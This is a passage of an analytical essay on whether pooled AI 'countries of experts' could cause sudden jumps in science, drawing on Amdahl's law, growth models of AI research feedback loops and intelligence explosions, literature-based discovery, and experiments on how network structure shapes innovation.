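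Even if all these conditions held, researchers could not locate the threshold in advance with present methods. They would have to count links between ideas, including those that AI systems could make and people haven't, and there is no agreed test for what counts as a link. Small errors would matter a lot. If the estimate were one link per field, give or take 10%, the main island might contain none of all knowledge or 18% of it. The theory does offer a warning sign, which is that the islands grow as the threshold approaches. Below the threshold, the average island that a random point belongs to has 1 / (1 − c) points, which is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Nobody has the data to measure these islands, but it would be worth watching whether the chains of fields behind new discoveries are rapidly getting longer.

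Results in the world can also have thresholds. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which each person adopts something new once enough others have. For example, among 100 laboratories, the first might adopt an AI method regardless of the others, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have adopted it. If the second laboratory waits for two others instead of one, only the first adopts the method. The laboratories' average caution barely changes, so a survey of average attitudes would not detect the difference.

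### Amdahl's law

The arguments so far concern how many advances are possible. Amdahl's law concerns how fast a project can go when only part of it speeds up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it at 100 times the normal speed. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project takes just under two days and is about 50 times faster.

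| Share of work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

People usually cite Amdahl's law as an argument against explosive progress, and it does limit the gains from faster thinking alone. If a tenth of a laboratory's work stays at the old pace, making the rest 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster adds little to its overall speed. But the law also implies large gains from reducing the share of slow work. With thinking machines 100 times faster than people, the same laboratory would become more than five times faster overall by automating nine tenths of its remaining slow work. A jump in results could therefore follow the purchase of laboratory robots or a change in the rules for trials, even if the AI gained no new ability, and forecasters who tracked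 only AI models would miss it.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applied Amdahl's law to the country of geniuses. Liang supposed that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine execution, such as running assays and screening compounds, and that the other 10% is generating insights. Each insight depends on understanding the results of the one before, so adding agents cannot speed up that 10%. This limits the overall speed-up to about tenfold, which Liang says matches Amodei's estimate for biology. The match is loose, because Liang describes that estimate as a century of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is a tenfold to twentyfold speed-up. The 90–10 split is also illustrative, and a 95–5 split would raise the limit to twentyfold.

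The argument depends on two separate claims, that insight is serial and that it stays at its present pace. Liang drops the second claim when discussing self-improving AI, where a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of serial insight into a few days. If routine work went 100 times faster and insight 10 times faster, the two ends of Amodei's range, the formula would give an overall speedup of about 53 times. If both went 100 times faster, it would give 100. The tenfold limit holds only if insight stays at human speed, as it most obviously would if people were still supplying it.

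Liang's main model counts the human effort needed to direct AI agents. It divides a task into decisions, a fixed fraction of which are new to the agent and need a person's judgement. People also break the task into pieces, check outputs and correct errors, all of which take more effort as the task grows. Better agents need less human effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the effort. Liang excludes AI systems that form and pursue their own goals, so the model has little bearing on experts that rarely need direction.

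The claim that insight is serial is more plausible, but it supports less than Liang concludes from it. Suppose that the next insight lies at the end of one of 1,000 approaches, and that each takes a day to try. One researcher will need about 500 days on average, while a thousand researchers who divide the approaches among them will need one day. The insight after that must still wait for this one, but only for a day. Extra agents fail to help only when an insight comes from a single, indivisible train of thought. Separate chains of insights can also proceed in parallel, and Amodei believes that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another.

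Liang says the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task. If 10% of the decisions in a task of 5,000 stay new to the agent, people must make 500 of them. If the agent learns as it goes, so that the chance of meeting something new falls to a half at the second decision, a third at the third and so on, people make about nine. Deployed AI models mostly lack this kind of continual learning. Liang's evidence for the model comes mainly from studies of coding tools in early to mid 2025, and the simulations only work out what the assumptions imply.

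Liang also, oddly, counts assays as work that AI speeds up, although cells grow at their own pace. Liang acknowledges that physical delays are a separate bottleneck, which the model leaves out. If waiting for experiments takes up 10% of a project and nothing shortens it, the limit is again tenfold, so the figure could be right even though the reason for it is wrong.

### Experiments, data, complexity and people

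Amodei puts the speed of the outside world first in his list of limits. If a line of research takes ten rounds, each with nine months of thinking and three months of experiment, people need ten years to finish it. Minds that think 100 times faster would still need a little over two and a half years, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. Amodei accepts that some minimum number of rounds is unavoidable, but greater intelligence might reduce the number that people now need. If better choices cut the ten rounds to four, the research would take about a year. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this gain because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Researchers might also find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required experiments on live animals.

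A lack of data can stop even very clever scientists. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until it had helped to build a bigger accelerator. He thinks biology lacks clear data more than it lacks data in general, and replies that AI would design the instruments and run the experiments as well as analyse the results. Drawing on his experience as a biologist rather than on a data set, he guesses that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He also guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

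Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead, however much one knows, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements that are 1,000 times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Often, though, a problem can be solved without such a prediction. For example, a doctor who can edit a faulty gene does not have to calculate all the effects it would have had.

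Laws, habits and institutions also limit what technologies achieve. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but had much less effect than they might have. But he argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to measure. A drug with twice the effect can be tested on roughly a quarter as many patients with the same statistical confidence. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. This argument works better for medicine than for technologies that the public distrusts.

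Of the limits on the list, Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute. He expects the others to constrain progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought this too cautious, and wondered how anyone could be confident that there were no ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. No one can be confident of that, but even if such ways exist, we can't infer from this when someone will find them.

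### The cost of checking ideas

A million agents could propose combinations of ideas far faster than anyone could find out which ones work. Suppose a quick test approves every good combination and, by mistake, 5% of the bad ones. If 1% of the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 ideas are good, the test approves 4,995 good pairs and about 24,700 bad ones, so only about one approval in six is correct. A second such test with independent mistakes would raise this to about four in five. But if the second tester is a copy of the first, it may well make the same mistakes (correlated errors), and the second check would then add little.

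A larger search may not find much better ideas either. Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, assumed that ideas differ in quality and that very good ones are extremely rare, as very tall people are. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, about one idea in six has a quality above 1, and fewer than one in 3 million has a quality above 5. The best of a million ideas is typically about 4.8 and the best of 100 million about 5.7, so searching a hundred times as many ideas improves the best one by less than a fifth.

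Jones used this to explain why growth has been steady for a century even though the number of possible combinations explodes. Each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, so n ingredients allow 2ⁿ recipes. The best of that many draws has a quality of roughly 1.2 × √n, so quadrupling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, at half the rate. The rarity of improvements offsets the rapid growth in possible recipes, leaving ordinary exponential growth.

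The result would be very different if the quality of ideas followed a Pareto distribution, as the size of innovations may near the threshold in Silverberg and Verspagen's simulations. In the most unequal versions of that distribution, a hundred times as many draws can yield a best idea tens of times better. Much of the disagreement about surprises stems from different views about which of these distributions real ideas follow, and past experience can't easily settle the question because the best ideas are so rare.

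Steady growth in Jones's model also requires researchers to sort through all the recipes at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that progress slows if sorting is expensive. No machine could check every combination, because just 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office has more than 150,000 subclasses of technology. The explainer also describes a 2018 model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who argue that any AI must eventually meet more combinations than it can search efficiently. They still expect AI to help for a time in fields with too many combinations for people but not for machines, and to keep helping after that by showing researchers knowledge they would not have found themselves.

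Good scientists don't search by brute force. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the explainer quotes, wrote that sterile combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor". A theory can rule out countless candidates at once, as the conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. AI systems that judged ideas better would need fewer tests. If half of the candidates they tested worked instead of one in a hundred, they would need a fiftieth as many tests for the same number of successes.

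Pooling could improve that judgement. Clancy (2018), in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, modelled inventors who use up the best combinations but also learn which components go together. More than 80 years of American patents fitted the model. Human researchers seldom publish their failures, so others repeat them. Copies that recorded every failed combination in a shared memory would all learn from those failures, and this may matter more than spreading successes quickly.

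Results are also much harder to check in some fields than in others. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests in seconds, while a drug needs years of trials. Liang likewise expects automation to come soonest where machines can verify the output. If pooling knowledge produces a jump in real ability, it would most likely happen in mathematics and software, and that would not imply that a jump in medicine was about to follow.

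### The abstraction barrier

The arguments so far assume that AI systems can use whatever concepts a discovery needs. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility of an abstraction barrier, where models recombine human concepts without forming new ones. One reason to take this seriously is that language models learn mostly from text in which people use the concepts they already have. A hive mind could even strengthen the barrier, if Lawrence is right about the benefits of slow communication.

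New concepts matter because they shorten the search. Suppose a discovery needs the right ten out of 1,000 elements. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. If someone has already recognised and named two useful groups of five that make up those ten, the discovery is one of only 501,501 possible pairs among 1,002 items (the original elements plus the two groups). A mind that could combine elements but not form intermediate concepts would face the larger search every time.

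Recombining and inventing may be less distinct than the hypothesis implies. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that essentially any idea can be understood as a new configuration of existing parts, including every new concept if the parts are small enough. The barrier would then be a weakness in search, which could shrink gradually with better training. Neural networks also develop internal structures that nobody designed. Amodei mentions a computational mechanism that researchers discovered inside AI systems and others later found in the brains of mice. This is weak evidence against the barrier, because people had to look inside the network and describe what they saw, and the model itself did not output a new concept.

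Much progress might not need new concepts. Amodei's list of major advances includes optogenetics, which came from putting light-sensitive proteins into neurons so that scientists could make the cells fire by shining light on them. But it also includes the germ theory of disease, which required a new idea of what illness is. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas, and builds a model in which rising recombination can sustain growth.

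If the barrier is real, a country of experts might advance rapidly for a few years by working through the backlog of missed connections, then slow down until people supplied new concepts. If it isn't, the same burst could begin a lasting acceleration. The first years would look much alike in both cases, so forecasts extrapolated from them could be badly wrong.

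## Models of AI speeding up its own research

AI research can add to its own workforce in a way that drug research doesn't, because better AI systems can themselves do AI research. If a country of experts found a way to run its models on half as many chips, it could put twice as many researchers to work on the next improvement. Some forecasters expect this feedback loop to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems compress years of AI progress into months or less.

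Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI to automate AI research and development before most other fields, because the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and developers have detailed records of how their staff do it. Better software can also be used in further research almost at once, while better chips must first be manufactured.

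Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model given up to eight hours of research work produces about 500,000, so the daily output corresponds to 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and it could be ten times too high or too low. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

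### The growth equation

Most models of the feedback loop use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, long before his work on recipes:

growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the pace of progress if a is 1, but raises it by only 41% if a is 0.5, because some researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves its growth rate.

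While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows down if a is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), which shortens or lengthens the next doubling by the same factor. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

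| a − b | Tenth doubling takes | Total for ten doublings | Total for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.1 | 11.2 months | 84 months | 251 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient, and twenty about a million times. The path is smooth in all three cases. But a small error in the exponents greatly changes the forecast. Changing a − b from 0.1 to −0.1 nearly doubles the time ten doublings take and almost quadruples the time for twenty.

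Watching the early stages would hardly help a forecaster tell the fastest case from the slowest, because the first two doublings take 11.6 months in the fastest and 12.4 in the slowest.

### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that steady progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development required more and more research effort, because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. The same happens in AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement that developers can make only once.

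A field's past record can show whether its improvements get harder too quickly for a feedback loop to accelerate. For A to grow at a steady rate, the growth of L must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so a times the growth rate of labour must equal b times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio a / b, which economists call the return to research, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If it is above 1, full automation would accelerate progress, as long as nothing else got in the way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared these growth rates and concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

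Tadepalli gathered published estimates of the return and added a new one for the efficiency of running models. The last column below applies each central estimate to the earlier example, with b set to 1:

| Field | Return to research | Range | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 108 months |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 30 months |
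| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 13 months |

Only the estimate for language models has a range that lies wholly above 1.

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research, which gave a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and found that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. If the formula continued to hold, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later. They say this is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

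Their value for a is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Tadepalli assumes that a can't exceed 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If a were 1 and the ratio of a to b stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, but it might not if the ratio were lower.

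The true ratio may be lower. The estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing rapidly, and some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power but relatively small gains in smaller runs. Progress on a fixed stock of chips could therefore be slower than the estimates imply. But Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the ratio.

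### Computing power for experiments

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of AIs doing research grew a hundredfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much computing power to test ideas.

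How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. Higher values mean that more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose that labour and experiments start out equally important, and that labour then grows a hundredfold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output | Limit with unlimited labour |
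|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, earlier tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Their results ranged from fixed proportions to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call them inconclusive.

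Much of the dispute concerns the size of useful experiments. If researchers need bigger experiments as the leading models grow, a fixed stock of chips will allow fewer and fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might learn to do this better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough, but they would directly estimate how much progress depends on each.

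### The time it takes to go round the loop

The growth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up further research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model first, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the length of one such cycle.

One of his examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, shows why it matters. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this continued, speed would become infinite after four years, which mathematicians call a singularity. But if no doubling could take less than three months, speed would settle into ordinary exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

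Ord proves that when improvements come in separate generations, a singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is unlikely, and finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, continue for a while at a high but steady rate, and then level off. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even without a singularity.

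The time between model releases also affects what outsiders see. If software efficiency doubles every six months and a company releases a model every six months, each release is twice as efficient as the last. If progress became ten times faster and the release schedule stayed the same, each release would be about 1,000 times more efficient than the last. Outsiders would see a jump, even though people inside the company might see steady progress.

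The number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel may set another limit, as the title of Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests. The growth equation has no such limit. Even when *a* is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times faster, and a million times as many make progress 1,000 times faster. If some steps must be done in sequence, extra copies must eventually stop helping, as in Amdahl's law.

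Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A forecaster who reports a jump in ability should therefore say what the scale measures.

### Is the loop strong enough?

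Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current strength of the loop, while people still do much of the research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that a gain of one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point makes it 9% more productive, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

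At 9%, a one-point gain leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. So even a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can speed progress up considerably. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably with some help from AI. However, the 15% threshold may be too low. OpenAI has rapidly increased the computing power it gives to AI coding agents, so total research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If so, the return to research is lower, and each gain has to raise productivity by more to sustain the loop.

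Tadepalli's model adds a distinction between AI's efficiency and its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI researchers would have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improved, the same computing power would be spread over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

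Tadepalli's central estimates put both returns above the threshold of 1, with capability at 3.45 but efficiency at only 1.07. The efficiency estimate assumes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows 2.4-fold. If efficiency only doubled each year, its return would fall to 0.81 and the acceleration would not occur. In simulations that varied all the inputs, the acceleration occurred in 49% of cases. That share depends heavily on efficiency growth, which is poorly measured. It was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

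Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider a wider feedback loop in which research in one sector can help others and higher economic output can pay for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's argument about generation times casts doubt on the singularity, though growth could still be very fast.

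The papers' conclusions differ partly because they cover different situations. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak at present, while Chan and colleagues calculate what could happen once AI does all the research, so both could be right. But estimates of how fast efficiency responds to research also conflict, and returns of 1.07 and 1.89 lead to very different forecasts.

An acceleration might also be temporary or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until another part limits further progress. For example, if a program uses only half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. AI could also become far better at improving algorithms without much effect on the rest of the economy, where results are often harder to check.

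### What needs a hive mind and what needs only copies

Copies of an AI model can speed up AI research without sharing everything they learn. A developer trains a better model or makes an existing one cheaper to run, then starts more copies and sets them to work on the next version. The copies must pass their findings to whoever builds that version, but they can do this through reports and shared code, as human researchers do. The calculations by Chan, Tadepalli and Cunningham and their colleagues all work this way.

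A hive mind could strengthen the loop by raising a, since copies that shared their failures would repeat fewer experiments. An increase of 0.2 in a could cut the time for ten doublings in the earlier example from 84 months to 45. But similar copies would tend to have the same ideas, which would lower a. Both effects are hard to estimate from the history of human research, because people share less of what they learn and differ more from one another.

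In an example from Ord, researchers learn from one another, so each contributes more as their number rises. Even a weak effect of this kind could turn exponential growth into faster-than-exponential growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a group of developers who share improvements can sustain an acceleration together even when none could do so alone. For example, if each improvement at one of three companies leads to 0.5 times as much further improvement there and 0.3 times as much at each of the other two, the total is 1.1 times as much. Progress would die out at a company working alone, but it accelerates across the three together. Published papers and software could spread improvements well enough for this, even if the companies' models had no direct connection.

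Adding more copies may not make up for a lack of ability, however well the copies communicate. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard growth equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A hive mind would matter most if it let a group of weaker researchers make discoveries that none of them could make alone, and the equation has no term for that.

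## What the history of human science and technology shows

People have pooled knowledge across fields before, so history offers some evidence on whether a group can find what none of its members could find alone. In one of the clearest cases, Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. He got the idea from reading two sets of medical articles that did not cite each other. He wasn't a doctor and had done no experiments.

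### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes Swanson's method. He began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for articles about the blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. His argument combined 25 articles on how fish oil affects the blood with 34 on how such changes might relieve Raynaud's. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he analysed the titles by hand.

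Researchers call this literature-based discovery. One set of papers connects A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness), another connects B to C (Raynaud's), and the discovery is the link from A to C. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) distinguishes closed discovery, which starts with both A and C and looks for a connection, from open discovery, which starts with one concept and searches outwards. Open discovery is much harder. If published work ties a disease to 100 factors, and each factor to 100 substances, a searcher may have to consider 10,000 substances.

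Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned patients to take either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or olive oil. In a note on the trial, Swanson quoted the doctors' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". This is encouraging, but such a small trial doesn't settle how large the benefit is. The doctors said they expected a benefit because the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, so specialists might have reached the idea without Swanson. Even in this quick case, about two years passed between his paper and the first results.

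### How often the method has worked since

Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists others he found, including one between magnesium and migraine. *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes* credits the method with later contributions to research on cataracts, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes KnIT, a 2014 system that extracted facts from papers and proposed new enzymes that act on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours.

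These surveys list successes, but none gives a reliable count of the proposals that failed or that nobody tested, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) notes that several reviews have found the evaluation of such systems weak. One common test gives a system only the papers published before some date, then checks whether the links it proposes appear in later papers. This favours links that scientists were about to make anyway. The test would count a true connection as a mistake if nobody else found it for another 50 years.

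Forty years of searching have produced few famous examples, but this is only limited evidence that valuable connections are rare or hard to confirm, because the search was half-hearted and many of the tools were crude. *EpiphaNet* reports that Swanson's ideas had barely reached biomedical researchers, and that few studies had looked at scientists using such tools. A program that only detects which words appear together can't tell a substance that thins the blood from one that thickens it, although the second might make Raynaud's worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching over claims and evidence instead, and describes the task as well suited to machines because no person can read enough. A language model can do this kind of reading, so the modest record of older tools is a poor guide to how many links a country of experts would propose, though experiments would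 still have to confirm each one.

### Unusual combinations and small teams

Citation records cover millions of papers, though they measure attention, which is only loosely related to truth or usefulness. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cite the two together with how often chance would pair them. Papers that relied mainly on very common pairs but added a few rare ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, cite this result as part of their evidence that innovation depends on combining unrelated knowledge. But papers that relied mostly on unusual pairs did less well, which suggests that a mind able to draw on every field would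 still need to know one of them thoroughly.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the sources it had built on. Small teams more often produced disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop ideas that were already recent and popular. A country of experts could also work in small teams, for example by dividing fifty million copies into ten million teams of five.

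Neither study can show that unusual combinations or small teams cause better science. Failed projects are mostly missing from citation data. Suppose that 1,000 groups try an unusual combination, 900 fail and publish nothing, the other 100 publish one paper each, and ten of those papers become highly cited. The success rate among publications would be 10%, although only 1% of attempts succeeded. Widely read scientists may also write better papers for other reasons. Wu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by following the same people as they moved between teams, and most of the effect remained. But people choose a team to suit the project, and a speculative idea may attract only two or three people.

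AI allows a cleaner comparison. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) suggests training one model on field A and then field B, and another on B alone with the same computing power, then comparing their performance on B. Small tests in fluid dynamics have found a benefit from other disciplines. Ho adds that nobody yet has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge a model transfers between disciplines.

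### An experiment on full and partial sharing

In an experiment, researchers can control who shares with whom. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. In each of 72 trials, a player mixed three ingredients and received a score. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, one of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another of which unlocked B1. The best mixture with A1 unlocked A2, which led to A3, and the B path worked the same way. To get past A3 and B3, a player had to combine them.

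The students played in groups of six. In the fully connected groups, after every trial, everyone saw what the other five had made. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
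| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both went on to combine them. All seven were partly connected, which would happen only about once in 440 times if the way of sharing made no difference.

Full sharing went wrong because of the scoring rule. The best mixture of starting ingredients scored 48, while any mixture containing A1 scored more than 60. A player who had A1 could therefore reach B1 only by going back to a worse remedy, and every trial counted towards the player's pay. Players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials in almost 70% of cases. In a fully connected group, all six players followed the path of the first discovery and then had no reason to try the other. These groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average.

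The separate pairs copied success just as eagerly, but some had taken different paths before they met. Five partly connected groups failed, three of them because all three pairs happened to take the same path. Chance alone would produce about that many, since three pairs choosing at random between two paths will all agree a quarter of the time.

The fully connected groups were ahead in the early trials, so someone extrapolating from those trials would have wrongly predicted that they would finish ahead. The partly connected groups pulled ahead only after the visits began. An observer who knew the schedule of visits could have guessed when this would happen, but not what the groups would make.

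### When full sharing helps

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had earlier found the opposite. Their players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better even when the map had many misleading peaks. Derex and Boyd point out that a player in that game could reach any spot in a single move, so a group stuck on a low peak could still jump to a higher one. In their own game, each step had to build on earlier ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) adds that noise in Mason and Watts's groups preserved enough variety for rapid sharing to help.

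Derex, Perreault and Boyd explored the trade-off with a simulation of 600 people who invent, copy one another and sometimes copy badly. When inventing did not depend on variety, one united population did best, because splitting it slowed the spread of ideas and caused small groups to lose complex ones. They then required inventors to know more than one line of technology. When improving on a fifth-level invention required knowing eight different items, five groups did better than one, ten or sixty. When it required 13, ten groups did best. More frequent visits between the groups reduced the benefit, because everyone came to know the same things.

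More links between people can even produce a jump in skill. In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, skill rose suddenly when the average person had about five. More people were then learning and improving the same few techniques, and variety fell. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* likewise describes a model in which extra links always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of new traits. A hive mind might therefore make sudden progress in fields where it already had a good approach, and become less likely to find a different one.

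### What this means for a hive mind

Gradient averaging is the purest form of full connection, and engineers have tended to choose full connection elsewhere too. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) notes that work on groups of learning agents had concentrated on fully connected designs, although studies of people favoured partial connection for problems in which short-term gains lead away from the best solution. If important discoveries resemble the virus game, instant sharing could keep a hive mind from making them.

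An AI collective could avoid the trap more easily than people can. Its operators could assign groups of copies to different approaches, keep them apart for a while, and reward only the best final result, so that groups would not be penalized for exploring a path that looked poor. If ten groups choose between two paths at random, they all make the same choice only once in 512 times. Copies of one model would probably have the same preferences, so there is good reason to assign the paths. Groups could still share facts and failed experiments without revealing which approach was ahead.

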